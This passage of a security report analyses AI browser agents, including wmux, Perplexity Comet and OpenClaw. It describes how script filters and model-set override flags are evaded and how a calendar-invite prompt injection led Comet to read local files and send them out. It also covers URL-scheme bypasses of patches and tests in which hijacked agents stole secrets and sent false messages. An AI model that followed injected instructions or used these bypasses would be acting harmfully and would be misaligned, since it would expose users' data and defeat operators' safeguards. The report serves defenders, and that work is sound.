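A filter of this kind checks a script's text against a list of forbidden words, but there are many ways to write the same JavaScript operation. A script can look up a function by a name it assembles while running, so the forbidden word never appears in the text. It can also give a function a new name and call it by that. A longer list catches more spellings but never all of them. If a tool keeps its state between commands, an attacker can also split a script across several commands so that each piece looks harmless.

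Even a filter that recognized every spelling of fetch would leave other ways to send data out. Zechner (2025) points out that a script can also use an image, because the browser requests the image from whatever address the script supplies. wmux's description doesn't mention images or imports, and Zenity's attack used imports.

Some harmful scripts do nothing that looks suspicious. Reading page text and clicking buttons are normal uses of a script tool, but on a webmail page they are enough to read a message and press "Send".

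Filters also block harmless scripts. Glama's *Security Module Unit Tests*, a test file from another browser tool, lists scripts that the tool's filter should refuse. One of them sets a timer that does nothing. The developers had a reason to be cautious about timers, but many ordinary scripts use them. If wmux's filter looks for bare words, it could also refuse a script that closes a cookie notice. A model whose legitimate scripts are refused has a good reason to start using the override.

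Pattern checks are more useful when they are backed by a stronger boundary. Forge, another project that runs code for agents, has a validator (*validator.rs*) that bans `eval`, `Function`, dynamic imports and other patterns. Its comments describe the check as an extra layer that catches common escape attempts early and gives better error messages. The real boundary is an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine. A page-context script can't be isolated from the page in this way because it has to work inside the page, so a script that passes the filter has the page's access.

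wmux also had a route that went around its browser tools. In March 2026, Zurgli (2026), in *Security hardening for browser boundary, SSRF, FS bridge, profile isolation, exports*, reported that any client with wmux's token could send arbitrary CDP commands and so avoid the checks in the higher-level tools. Since CDP has a command for running scripts, a filter in `browser_evaluate` would not have covered this route. Zurgli proposed removing the raw CDP access. The project's owner merged the change on April 1 and reverted it the same day, for a reason unrelated to security: Zurgli had submitted it from the wrong account and wanted to send it again.

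### An override that the model can set

wmux's description says a caller may use `allowDangerous` after verifying that the script is trustworthy. The caller is normally the model. If hostile text has already persuaded the model to run a script, the same text can persuade it to add one more argument, and the tool's description tells the model which argument to add. The filter then does nothing, and no person has taken part in the decision.

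Two other wmux tools use the same design. According to PolicyLayer's *browser_cookies* and *browser_storage*, they refuse to read cookies or stored data on email, banking and login pages, where an attacker has the most to gain, unless the caller sets `allowSensitiveDomains`.

An override makes accidents less likely, gives a well-trained model a second chance to refuse, and leaves an unusual argument in the logs for someone to find later. But it still relies on the model's judgment.

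An operator can take the decision away from the model by placing a gateway in front of wmux that rejects any call containing the override. PolicyLayer offers rules that deny a tool or require approval for it. It also suggests limiting how often an agent may call the script tool, for example to ten times a minute, but that does little here because one script can do all the damage.

agent-browser, a command-line browser tool from Vercel Labs, treats this kind of override as a bug. agent-browser's *Changelog* (2026) lists three related fixes from one week in October. On October 22, the developers made the tool refuse actions when its policy file is invalid, where it had previously continued without the policy. Three days later, they stopped tool arguments from overriding the server's policy, network, file and host settings. On October 28, they closed another opening, in which an ordinary argument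 such as a page selector could carry a hidden option that replaced the list of allowed domains.

A setting outside the tool call is stronger only if the agent can't change it another way. Coding agents usually have a terminal and may be able to edit configuration files, much as Hand edited the file that held Claude in Chrome's site permissions. According to agent-browser's *Security*, the tool ignores policy settings and startup scripts in a configuration file it finds in the project folder. The operator has to put those in a personal configuration file or name a trusted file. That protects against a hostile file in a downloaded project, but not against an agent that can write to the personal file.

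### Script settings in Antigravity and agent-browser

Google's Antigravity is a platform on which AI agents write and test software. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes an administrator setting for JavaScript in the agent's browser, for organizations that use Antigravity through Gemini Enterprise. The table compares Antigravity with agent-browser and the two tools above.

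| Product | Scripts by default | Choices | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchTab | Off | On or off | The operator |
| wmux, `browser_evaluate` | On, with a pattern filter | Keep or skip the filter on each call | The caller, normally the model |
| Antigravity in Gemini Enterprise | Off | Disabled, Request review or Allowed | The administrator chooses the mode; under Request review, the user approves before the agent runs JavaScript |
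| agent-browser | On | Allow, deny or require confirmation | The operator sets the policy; the program controlling the agent, or a person, confirms |

Antigravity's setting is the clearest of the four for a person choosing between options. Its "Request review" option has the same limits as any script review. Google Cloud's defaults for other capabilities are looser. By default, the agent may run terminal commands without review, so a hijacked agent may not need a script tool. Its sandbox is also off, and the browser blocks no URLs until an administrator supplies a list of allowed ones. For individual users, a Google tutorial shows that Antigravity requires permission before it starts a debugging session with Chrome, but that permission covers the session, not a particular script.

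agent-browser imposes no restrictions on actions unless the operator adds them. A policy file can allow or deny categories of action, and the tool rejects a denied action immediately. The operator can also require confirmation for a category. The controlling program or a person at the terminal then has 60 seconds to answer before the tool denies the request. In the first arrangement, the answer is itself an agent-browser command. A developer whose model types its own commands therefore has to keep the confirm command out of the model's reach.

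The tool can also restrict where data goes by blocking all requests, including those for images, to domains outside an allowed list. This way, it does not need to recognize every piece of code that could send data. The list has to include the outside servers that a site uses for its images and scripts, or the site will break. The blocking can't stop a script from sending data through an allowed site, such as the user's webmail. Part of the blocking also runs inside the page, where a script could undo it, so agent-browser recommends denying the `eval` category as well.

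The `eval` category also covers adding a script to a page, registering one for future pages and replacing a page's content, which a check on the eval command alone would miss. But the documentation puts `waitforfunction`, which waits for a JavaScript condition, in the `wait` category, and its sample restrictive policy allows `wait` while leaving out `eval`. According to the documentation, the tool checks some commands under two categories, such as a command that finds a button and clicks it, but no second check is mentioned for JavaScript conditions. A developer who wants to rule out scripts should deny `wait` too, or first test whether a harmless JavaScript condition still runs when the policy denies `eval`.

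## Perplexity Comet: local files opened through file URLs

Perplexity, an AI search company, built the Comet browser on Chromium and gave it an assistant that can click, type and open pages for the user. Published descriptions of the assistant's commands list none for running scripts. In late 2025, a calendar invitation could make the assistant read files on the user's computer and send their contents to a stranger through the command for opening URLs alone. Perplexity then blocked file URLs in code, and researchers got around the block twice.

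### How commands reach the browser

The model that controls Comet runs on Perplexity's servers. *Perplexity Comet*, a study by the security research team Zenity Labs, traces how the model's requests reach the page. The user types into a side panel, which is a web page from perplexity.ai. When the model has to use the browser, the server sends a task to the panel, which forwards it to comet-agent, an extension that comes with Comet. The extension opens a second connection to the server and receives commands over it, such as to open an address, fill in a field, click a given point or return a page's text.

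One function in the extension routes these commands to the code that carries them out, and Comet's navigation checks are in that function. They refuse:

- the browser's own pages, such as its settings and password manager
- addresses that start with `file://` or `view-source:file://`
- certain types of document
- addresses on a list that Perplexity maintains
- domains that the user has blocked in the assistant's settings

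Any address that matches none of these opens, so this is a blocklist and not a scheme allowlist.

The checks are well placed because the model can only request a page, and ordinary code on the user's machine decides whether to open it. Checking commands where they arrive also avoids PinchTab's mistake of guarding one command but not another. Requests to open a tab or fetch a page's content can also arrive over the first connection, through the side panel, and Zenity Labs does not say whether the same checks cover them.

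The description is undated, but its view-source entry means that it describes Comet after the repairs of early 2026. In October 2025, the agent had no such limit. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told The Register that Perplexity had not restricted the agent's access to the file system, according to *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* (Jungco, 2026).

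### From a calendar invitation to a local file

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the attack. The researchers first asked Comet directly to open a folder on the computer, and it did. This step was normal behavior, since any Chromium browser will open a local folder for its user.

They then set up two Google accounts, one for an attacker and one for a victim. The attacker's account sent the victim a job interview invitation, with ordinary details at the top and hidden instructions far below. The victim asked Comet to accept the meeting. Comet read the whole invitation and followed the instructions to a website the researchers controlled. Following more instructions there, it opened a file URL, browsed the computer's folders and opened a file of dummy passwords. Finally, Comet put the passwords into a web address on the researchers' server and opened that address, which the server recorded.

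Chromium does not let a web page open a file URL, yet Zenity Labs reports that a button on the site redirected the agent to one. Zenity Labs does not explain why the browser allowed this. The agent may have taken the address from the page and opened it with its own navigation command, which the browser would treat as the user's choice.

The user had little chance to step in. In one version of the attack, Comet showed a warning after the data had left. In another, the agent worked in the background and showed no warning.

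The researchers call the technique "intent collision". The model merged the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan, in which opening files seemed to be part of accepting a meeting. The researchers give no success rate, but note that an attacker can test the attack on a private account as often as necessary and then send the real target one invitation.

### What the attack needed

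The attack required the model to follow text from the invitation, the browser to let the agent open file URLs, and the agent to have a way to send data out. Blocking any one of these would have stopped it, but each also matters for other attacks.

In Zenity's announcement of March 3, 2026, Bargury said of the wider family of attacks, "This is not a bug." That fairly describes the model's tendency to follow injected text, which no developer knows how to remove completely. It fits the missing limit on file URLs less well, because that was an ordinary omission that a few lines of code could address.

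An attacker can steal data from websites with only injected text and a way to send the data out. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that four injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail through the assistant. Gmail uses https, so blocking file URLs would not have stopped these attacks.

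The same is true of Zenity's companion study, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, in which Comet opened the 1Password web vault, revealed the stored passwords and sent them out through normal web requests. The agent did not need a flaw in 1Password. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* explains that the agent had the same access as the user if the user was already signed in. Users could reduce this risk by adding the vault's domain to Comet's list of blocked sites or by keeping the vault locked while the agent works.

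The browser's ability to send data to the attacker is the hardest condition to remove, because a browser has to open web addresses. A scheme check can't block the transfer, since the address that carries the stolen data begins with https like any ordinary web address. An allowlist of domains can block the attacker's server, but only if the user's task involves a small, known set of sites.

### The repairs

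Perplexity confirmed the problem and rated it critical. The repair took almost four months, most of it before the first patch.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2025 | Zenity reports the attack to Perplexity |
| November 21 | Bugcrowd, the platform handling the report, raises it to its highest priority |
| December 4 | Perplexity acknowledges the report and says it is working on a fix |
| January 23, 2026 | Perplexity issues the first fix |
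| January 27 | Zenity confirms that the original route is closed, but finds that addresses starting with `view-source:file:` still open |
| February 11 | Perplexity issues a second patch |
| February 13 | Zenity confirms that the second patch works |

Perplexity started working on a fix for the bypass the day Zenity reported it, and Zenity extended its publication deadline from 90 to 120 days. The patches stop Comet's agent from opening local files but still let the user open them, so users lose little.

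Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an undated overview, reports another bypass after the February confirmation. The researchers added `#.pdf` or `#.html` to the end of an address. The part of a URL after the # sign normally identifies a place within a document, and the browser doesn't use it to find the file, so the same file opens with or without it.

Zenity does not explain why the filter let these addresses through. A filter that checked only the scheme would have refused them, so Comet's filter probably made an exception for some types of document and judged the type by the last few letters of the address. Whoever writes the address controls those letters. Zenity says it reported the additional bypasses to Perplexity, but does not say whether Perplexity has fixed this one.

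### One URL inside another

The view-source bypass worked because the check and the browser interpreted the same address differently.

A URL parser takes everything before the first colon as the scheme, so it reads the scheme of an address that begins with `view-source:file:` as `view-source`. It treats the file URL as text after the scheme and finds no host. A rule that blocks the `file` scheme therefore doesn't match the address, and neither does a list of blocked domains.

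The browser, however, opens the inner URL. For a password file, the source text is the file's contents. For a folder, it includes the names of the files inside, so the agent could still search the disk.

Other addresses also contain a second address. Firefox's reader view puts the article's URL inside an address that begins with `about:`. On Windows, `microsoft-edge:` followed by a web address opens that address in Edge. A blob URL contains the origin of the page that created it, so a check must read past the first colon to identify which site the data belongs to.

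A developer can handle wrapped URLs by using a scheme allowlist or by having the check unwrap the address and judge the innermost URL. Unwrapping requires knowing every wrapper the browser supports, including any that a later version adds. According to Zenity Labs, Comet instead adds the one known combination to its list of forbidden prefixes.

| Address begins with | Check that refuses the scheme `file` | Check that refuses `file://` and `view-source:file://` | Check that accepts only http and https |
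|---|---|---|---|
| `file://` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `view-source:file://` | Opens | Refused | Refused |
| `view-source:https://` | Opens | Opens | Refused |
| `http://localhost` | Opens | Opens | Opens |

The allowlist would have stopped the original attack and both bypasses, even if nobody had thought of view-source URLs. Comet's agent has little need for schemes outside the allowlist, except to load a blank page when it opens a tab. Other tools face the same choice. Playwright MCP restricts file URLs by default, and OpenClaw's navigation check also has to handle them.

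Zenity argues that each fix closed only the route the researchers had disclosed, and that an agent that follows untrusted instructions will almost always find another. This is too pessimistic about local files, because a better check was available, but it is more convincing about the user's data as a whole. One reason is that Comet also opened pages served by programs on the user's own machine (last row of the table), and Zenity used one of those programs to take control of the computer.

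### A rule in code and an instruction to the model

In response to the attack, Perplexity added the rule against file URLs and made the agent stricter about asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. Zenity Labs calls the rule a hard boundary and the request for confirmation a soft one.

Under the rule, the extension checks an address against a list, and nothing written in an invitation can change the result. Asking for confirmation is a weaker protection because it depends on the model classifying an action as sensitive. In the attack, the model had already treated searching the disk as part of the user's task. Zenity still considers the stricter confirmations an important step, but advises developers to treat the agent as untrusted.

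Perplexity has taken much the same position, which its researchers and their colleagues set out in a response to the US standards institute NIST dated six days after Zenity's public announcement. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers label text as coming from the developer, the user or an outside source, and train the model to give some labels priority. But the model still receives everything as one sequence, so the boundaries between the roles "remain a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee". Zenity's invitation took advantage of this by imitating the format that Comet uses for its own internal reminders.

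Li and colleagues therefore want a last layer of conventional code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces. They would keep the other layers, because nobody can list every legitimate sequence of actions for an assistant that takes open-ended requests. They also share Zenity's concern about approval fatigue.

One of their examples of such code is a pattern check on a command's inputs. A rule in code gives the same answer every time, even when the answer is wrong, and Comet's first patch let `view-source:file:` through for anyone who tried it. But a developer can test the rule, find the gap and close it. Nobody can do this with a model's judgment, because a model that refuses a request today may still accept slightly different wording tomorrow.

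Perplexity has since published figures on how much the wording of a prompt injection matters. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. Each attack began with an injection in its original wording. If that failed, another model revised the text based on the agent's behavior, for up to 64 attempts in total.

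| Model | Tasks where the original text succeeded | Tasks where the original or a revision succeeded | Same, for attacks that had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column counts attacks that needed a change in the test environment, not those that only needed a false or altered answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted these much better than the other models. But even 7.90% is far above the 0.28% of attempts that succeeded against Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's browser test, which used fixed attacks developed against an older model. The two tests also use different tasks and definitions of success, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of revising the attacks alone. Companies have released newer models since, and the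 tested agents had no separate detector screening the pages. Still, the method resembles what Zenity did by hand with its two Google accounts.

A model may also follow an injection that it can recognize. Chen and colleagues showed each model the same pages twice, once asking it to detect attacks and once giving it an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged that injection in the detection test. Telling a model to watch for attacks is therefore weak protection, even when it can recognize them.

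A separate detector can screen pages before the agent reads them. Perplexity's small detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML form, compared with about 14% for GPT-6 Astra. Even at the lower rate, if one page in a thousand contained an injection, the detector would raise about 13 false alarms for every real attack. A rule against file URLs avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the page is hostile.

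### Messages from any perplexity.ai page

Two months before Zenity's report, the security firm Hacktron had found another way to read local files through Comet, one that needed no prompt injection. Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) describes how the researchers sent commands directly to the browser's extension.

A browser extension can declare which websites may send it messages. Comet's extension accepted messages from every subdomain of perplexity.ai, so a flaw in any of those sites could expose the browser. The researchers found such a flaw on a site for a fellowship program. Its logout page accepted a URL to open after logout but did not check the scheme, so a javascript URL ran as a script in the page. A firewall blocked the usual attack text, but the researchers found a spelling it didn't block.

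From that page, a script could use several of the extension's functions. One, apparently left over from testing, opened any address and returned the page's contents. It accepted file URLs, so it could return local files as well as pages from other sites. Other functions let the researchers open Gmail and read the page, or give the agent a task, which they used to change the user's Perplexity username. The script therefore had universal XSS, as with Claude's script tool, but the researchers did not manage to run programs on the computer.

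Hacktron reported the flaw on August 19, 2025. Perplexity released a patch within 24 hours, and Hacktron confirmed the fix on August 21 and received a $6,000 bounty. Hacktron doesn't describe what the patch changed. An exact-origin check, like the one Anthropic later added to Claude in Chrome, would remove the risk from forgotten subdomains, but the functions behind the messages also need a URL check. The patch blocked Hacktron's attack, but the agent's navigation command still opened file URLs when Zenity tested it in October.

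## OpenClaw: a navigation check and the actions that went around it

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat message. It can run shell commands, edit files, send messages and control a browser. Between February and May 2026, its developers fixed the browser's navigation check in at least eight releases. Most of the fixes addressed the same weakness. The check examined the URL in a command, but a browser can reach a new page without a command that contains one.

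*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) explains why such gaps matter more in OpenClaw than in ordinary software. Its agents read untrusted content, continue tasks on their own, accept plug-ins, and often have access to files and credentials. These properties are manageable individually but unstable in combination.

### How the agent moves and reads pages

The model's browser commands go through OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, to a control server. The server controls a Chromium browser over CDP and uses the Playwright library for clicks and typing. By default, the agent uses a browser profile separate from the user's everyday one. The user can log in to accounts in the agent's profile or let the agent attach to the everyday browser. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* advises operators to treat any profile with logins as sensitive.

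Some commands, such as `navigate`, contain a URL. Others, which OpenClaw groups as `act`, specify an element to click, text to type, a key to press or a script to run. Snapshot and screenshot commands return what is on the page. Any `act` command may change which page is open, and a snapshot will then return the new page.

### File URLs

Before release 2026.2.21, a caller could open files on the computer with an ordinary navigation command. The check was a function named `assertBrowserNavigationAllowed`. It examined http and https URLs and allowed every URL with another scheme, according to GitHub's *GHSA-45CG-2683-GFMQ* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-32008. In outline, the repair changed the function like this:

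```
before:
    if the scheme is http or https:
        refuse if the policy forbids the host
    allow                                  # file URLs ended up here

after:
    if the URL is about:blank: allow
    if the scheme is not http or https: refuse
    refuse if the policy forbids the host
    allow
```

The developers probably allowed local files unintentionally. The function compared a URL's host with a policy, and because a local file's URL had no host to compare, the function finished without blocking it. Once the file was open, a snapshot returned its text. The caller could read any file that OpenClaw's user account could read, including configuration files and secrets.

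The repaired function is a scheme allowlist with one exception for the blank page, so it should also refuse view-source URLs, although the advisory doesn't mention them. Such URLs got past Perplexity's first patch for Comet.

### Redirects, clicks and key presses

A permitted URL can still lead to a forbidden page, because the server may redirect the browser to another address, which may redirect it again. In March, a change titled *fix(browser): enforce redirect-hop SSRF checks* made OpenClaw's strict mode block navigation that redirects through a private network. OpenClaw now also won't open a tab in a remote browser if it can't inspect the tab's redirects.

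Clicks were harder to cover, because a command to click element 12 contains no URL. The element may be a link, a button that runs a script, or the button that submits a form. GitHub's *GHSA-VR5G-MMX7-H897* (2026) describes how, up to release 2026.4.5, a click or similar interaction could start a navigation that skipped the usual checks. A page could contain a button that led to a private address, and the agent's click would take the browser there. Release 2026.4.8 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-41912.

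The next release fixed a more serious version of the problem. The browser accepts CDP connections at an http address on the user's machine, so a scheme allowlist doesn't block that address. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.9* reports that an attacker could use interactions or scripts to move the browser to this address, and from there open and read the file pages that `navigate` refused. The February allowlist still worked, but OpenClaw applied it before passing commands to CDP, so an attacker who reached CDP directly could bypass it.

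Because of this flaw, CVE-2026-43577, a check on local files also depends on a check on local network addresses. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35631*, release 2026.4.9 added a second check of the browser's URL after an interaction causes navigation, and it blocks pages that break the policy.

OpenClaw had exposed CDP before, in a relay that lets the agent use the signed-in Chrome through an extension. From release 2026.1.20 until 2026.2.1, the relay's CDP connection required no token. GitHub's *OpenClaw's Browser Relay /cdp websocket is missing auth* (2026) explains that a website open in the browser could connect to the relay, read cookies from other tabs and run JavaScript in them. That attack needed neither a prompt injection nor the agent's cooperation. Clients that use the relay's newer protocol must now answer a signed challenge with a single-use proof, but OpenClaw still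 accepts the older login methods by default during a migration period.

The second check in 2026.4.9 did not fully check some key presses and typed submissions, although pressing Enter in a search box can load a page just as a click can. GitHub's *GHSA-536Q-MJ95-H29H* (2026) lists this flaw, CVE-2026-43580, as fixed in 2026.4.10, where the developers applied a "three-phase" guard to the interactions that can navigate, including these two.

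The same release closed several related gaps:

- Commands that controlled the user's already running browser had lacked the policy checks, as Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes. That browser is usually the one with the most logged-in accounts.
- Commands for selecting and closing tabs had also bypassed the policy, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42439* (2026).
- A hostname could pass the check and then lead somewhere else. In this attack, called DNS rebinding, the attacker controls what address a name stands for. The name stands for a permitted address when the check looks it up and for a private one when the browser does. OSV's *CVE-2026-43582* (2026) rates the attack as difficult.

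According to OpenClaw's release notes, all `act` requests also now go through central code that handles and dispatches them. This makes it harder to forget a check for an individual command, as PinchTab's developers did with the wait command.

### Pages already open in a tab

A navigation check offers no protection once a forbidden page is open. The user may have opened it, or the tab may have navigated to it after the last check. The commands that read pages therefore need their own checks, which OpenClaw added in stages.

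Before release 2026.4.14, the snapshot, screenshot and tab commands did not consistently check where the browser had ended up. OSV's *CVE-2026-42436* (2026) reports that a caller could use them to see internal pages that the policy should have blocked.

Release 2026.4.29 extended the checks to debugging and export commands. Before that, a caller who could refer to an open tab could inspect or export a blocked private page, because these commands reused the tab without reapplying the policy. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, which reproduces the advisory GHSA-hcm3-8f6r-6xwg, recommends that operators of older versions close blocked tabs before using those commands.

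CVE-2026-53812 let an agent read a page at a private address that it could not have opened directly. The agent first opened a permitted page that the attacker controlled. After the initial check, an interaction with that page moved the tab to the private address, and a later `evaluate` command read the private page without checking the address. The April repairs were meant to stop interactions from moving the tab this way, but some still could. Release 2026.5.18 was the first stable version with a fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or high.

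For operators who could not upgrade at once, Corgea's *OpenClaw's browser act interactions could bypass private-network navigation checks* relays the advisory's advice to keep the browser off untrusted pages when it can reach sensitive private services. This advice is sound but hard to follow, since most uses of a web agent involve pages that somebody else wrote.

### Private networks, closed by default

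The checks on private addresses protected few people while the policy allowed those addresses. Until release 2026.4.14, OpenClaw's browser could open private-network pages by default, even where its developers had intended to restrict access. OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-43527, reports that this exposed internal services and metadata endpoints. A metadata endpoint is an address inside a cloud provider's network where a rented server can fetch information about itself, often including credentials.

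OpenClaw now blocks private addresses unless the operator allows them. The setting `dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork` opens the whole private network, and its name will probably alert operators to the risk. An operator can instead list single hosts under `allowedHostnames`, for example to let the agent test a website on the same machine. The documented entries are hostnames without ports, so an operator who adds `localhost` for one test server should assume that the agent can also reach other programs on the machine, perhaps including the browser's CDP address.

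A separate list, `blockedHostnames`, overrides every exception. It also applies to public sites, so an operator could use it to keep the agent out of webmail. The pattern `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, so blocking the whole domain requires both entries.

The policy also has to cover OpenClaw's own connections. To control a remote browser, OpenClaw contacts a known address, and the reply contains the address to use for CDP. A researcher found that OpenClaw could accept an address in this step that the policy should have blocked, so its developers had to repair this step as well. Bluedot's *Finding a High-Severity Browser Security Issue in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.5. OpenClaw now has to connect to the same endpoint that passed the check, and checking the name in the reply again isn't enough.

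### The present check before, during and after an action

OpenClaw's *Browser configuration* describes how the repaired parts now fit together. A command that contains a URL gets a check before the browser opens anything. For an interaction, where the destination is unknown beforehand, OpenClaw watches the browser's requests instead:

```
navigate(url):
    check the URL, and refuse if the policy forbids it
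    open it

act(command):
    start intercepting page loads     # the main page and any frames
    carry out the command
    keep intercepting for 250 milliseconds
    check the URL where the tab ended up
```

Interception improves on the April design because it stops a forbidden page load before the browser sends the HTTP request. A check of the final URL runs only after the page has loaded, when the private service has already received a request and may have acted on it, even if the agent never sees the reply.

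OpenClaw keeps watching for navigation for 250 milliseconds after every guarded action, because a page often starts loading the next one shortly after a click. Over 40 separate actions, this adds ten seconds. A longer wait would slow the agent further, and a hostile page could still delay navigation until the wait ended.

If a tab ends up on a forbidden page, OpenClaw tries to prevent the agent from using it. According to OpenClaw's *Browser control API*, the list of tabs still shows the tab's title but leaves its URL empty. Being listed doesn't give the agent permission to use the tab, and OpenClaw checks each later attempt to read the page or act on it. The live video view stops its capture whenever the tab navigates and starts a new one only after the new address passes the check.

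The one exception is closing a tab, which OpenClaw now deliberately does without checking the URL. Closing a page doesn't contact its address, and a check would only stop the agent from closing forbidden tabs. In April, the developers had treated the missing check as part of a vulnerability.

The documentation lists the guarded interactions as clicking, hovering, dragging, scrolling, selecting, pressing keys, typing, filling in forms and running scripts with `evaluate`. It does not list `wait`, although a wait condition can be a script that navigates to another page. An operator who leaves script execution enabled should test whether the guard also covers wait conditions.

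### What request interception misses

OpenClaw states plainly that its interception is not a network firewall, and lists what can get past it:

- **Redirects.** The interception applies to the request that starts a page load, not to the further requests that follow when a server redirects the browser. The final URL reveals where the chain ended but not which addresses the browser contacted along the way.
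- **A popup's first request.** When a page opens a new window, the window's first request can leave before OpenClaw intercepts its traffic.
- **Service workers.** A service worker is a script that a website installs in the browser to handle requests in the background, for example so that the site works offline. Its traffic does not pass through the interception.
- **Late page code.** A script on the page can wait until the 250 milliseconds are over and then change the address.
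- **Background requests.** Pages also request images, data and other parts, and OpenClaw does not intercept every path that these requests can take.

If late code moves a tab to a private page, the agent's next read still triggers a check, so the attacker may be able to send a request but should not get the page's text. For an image or data request, the same-origin policy normally stops the page's script from reading the reply. The remaining danger is that a request alone can change something on a private service, such as a badly designed router that accepts new settings through a URL.

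Another leak occurs below the level of HTTP. Chromium may connect to a server in advance when it predicts the user will go there, and it did so for some page loads that OpenClaw then blocked. OpenClaw now tries to turn this prediction off each time it starts its own browser, but a browser that was already running may not have the setting.

OpenClaw describes the final-URL check as a way to detect and quarantine a forbidden page. According to its documentation, complete prevention requires the owner to isolate the browser's network traffic or route it through a proxy that enforces the policy. An operator can't combine such a proxy with the built-in check just by adding a browser option, because strict mode refuses explicit proxy options unless the operator also allows private-network access. The restriction therefore has to come from the surrounding system, such as a container or firewall.

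### Script evaluation as a trusted-operator feature

None of these repairs limits what a script can do on a permitted page, and OpenClaw's maintainers did not intend them to. They consider `evaluate` a feature for a trusted operator. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists it as an "intentional operator capability when enabled" and states that a command is not a vulnerability merely because it runs JavaScript.

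The position follows from how the maintainers define trust. Each gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other, and the operator trusts anyone who logs in to it. The maintainers close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox. The navigation flaws qualified because they got around the network policy. An attack like Zenity's email to Claude in Chrome probably would not qualify if the policy allowed the webmail site and scripts were on.

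The maintainers have a reasonable case for not publishing an advisory for every powerful tool that works as designed, because operators would then have more trouble finding the advisories that require an upgrade. OpenClaw's default settings let the agent run shell commands on the computer without asking, so the script command is often not the most dangerous tool available. Operators may also need it, for example to read data that a page doesn't display.

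But the agent may follow instructions written by someone other than the person who logged in. OpenClaw's reference for the browser commands warns that `evaluate` and script conditions in `wait` run arbitrary JavaScript in the page, and that "prompt injection can steer this." It recommends turning scripts off if the operator doesn't need them. The trust model also advises people to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage this can cause. These warnings are hard to reconcile with leaving scripts on by default. PinchTab's developers also treat the operator as trusted, but they leave scripts off until the operator enables them.

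The same difficulty affects how to read the advisories, several of which required an authenticated caller:

| Flaw | Fixed in | Access that the advisory or its score assumed |
|---|---|---|
| File URLs, CVE-2026-32008 | 2026.2.21 | A logged-in gateway user who can use the browser tool |
| Navigation by clicking, CVE-2026-41912 | 2026.4.8 | GitHub: an attacker with local access but no privileges; OSV's *CVE-2026-41912* (2026): low privileges, and some involvement by a user |
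| The local CDP address, CVE-2026-43577 | 2026.4.9 | VulnCheck: low privileges; GitLab's *GHSA-qmwg-qprg-3j38* (2026): no privileges, but a user has to do something |
| Key presses and form submission, CVE-2026-43580 | 2026.4.10 | GitHub: no privileges, but some involvement by a user; OSV's *CVE-2026-43580*: low privileges |
| Snapshots and screenshots, CVE-2026-42436 | 2026.4.14 | An authenticated caller |
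| Private networks open by default, CVE-2026-43527 | 2026.4.14 | OSV lists two scores, one with low privileges and one with none |
| Tabs already open, GHSA-hcm3-8f6r-6xwg | 2026.4.29 | A caller who can refer to an open tab |
| An action followed by a script, CVE-2026-53812 | 2026.5.18 | An authenticated caller who interacts with an attacker's page |

Organizations that scored the same flaw disagreed about who the attacker was. A rating of "low privileges required" fits a person who has some access to the gateway and misuses it, while a rating of no privileges but some user involvement is closer to prompt injection, where the attacker publishes a page and waits for an agent to visit.

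As with PinchTab's token, requiring an authenticated caller offers little protection when the caller is a hijacked agent. CVE-2026-53812 fits this case especially well because it involves a caller interacting with an attacker's page, which can happen during a web agent's ordinary browsing. According to the advisory for the open tabs, the practical impact depends partly on "whether lower-trust input can reach that path", and the text of a web page is such input.

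Promptfoo's *OpenClaw at work* describes a test in which the company, which makes tools for testing AI systems, sent an OpenClaw agent with broad permissions to a malicious page. The agent disclosed what tools it had, read local documents, gathered secrets into new files and sent false incident messages to test receivers on the same machine. Promptfoo concludes that defenses should focus on what the agent can do rather than on the model. The test shows that a page's author can use an operator's tools through the agent, but it involved only one permissive setup, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

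In another part of the program, OpenClaw's maintainers distinguish between the model and the operator. An agent can change OpenClaw's configuration with a tool called `gateway`, and a guard is supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* describes a flaw in that guard. The developers maintained a list of forbidden settings by hand and did not keep it up to date as they added new settings to OpenClaw. A model manipulated by prompt injection could then make unsafe changes that persisted. Here the maintainers treated a manipulated model as an attacker, even though it was using a tool meant for the owner.

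If an operator sets `browser.evaluateEnabled` to false, OpenClaw also refuses `evaluate` and script conditions in `wait`. Its other commands for clicking, typing and reading still work. The setting is in a file in the user's home folder, which a hijacked agent with shell access may be able to edit, so the operator should restrict that access too.

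## Playwright MCP: restricting URL schemes and file access by default

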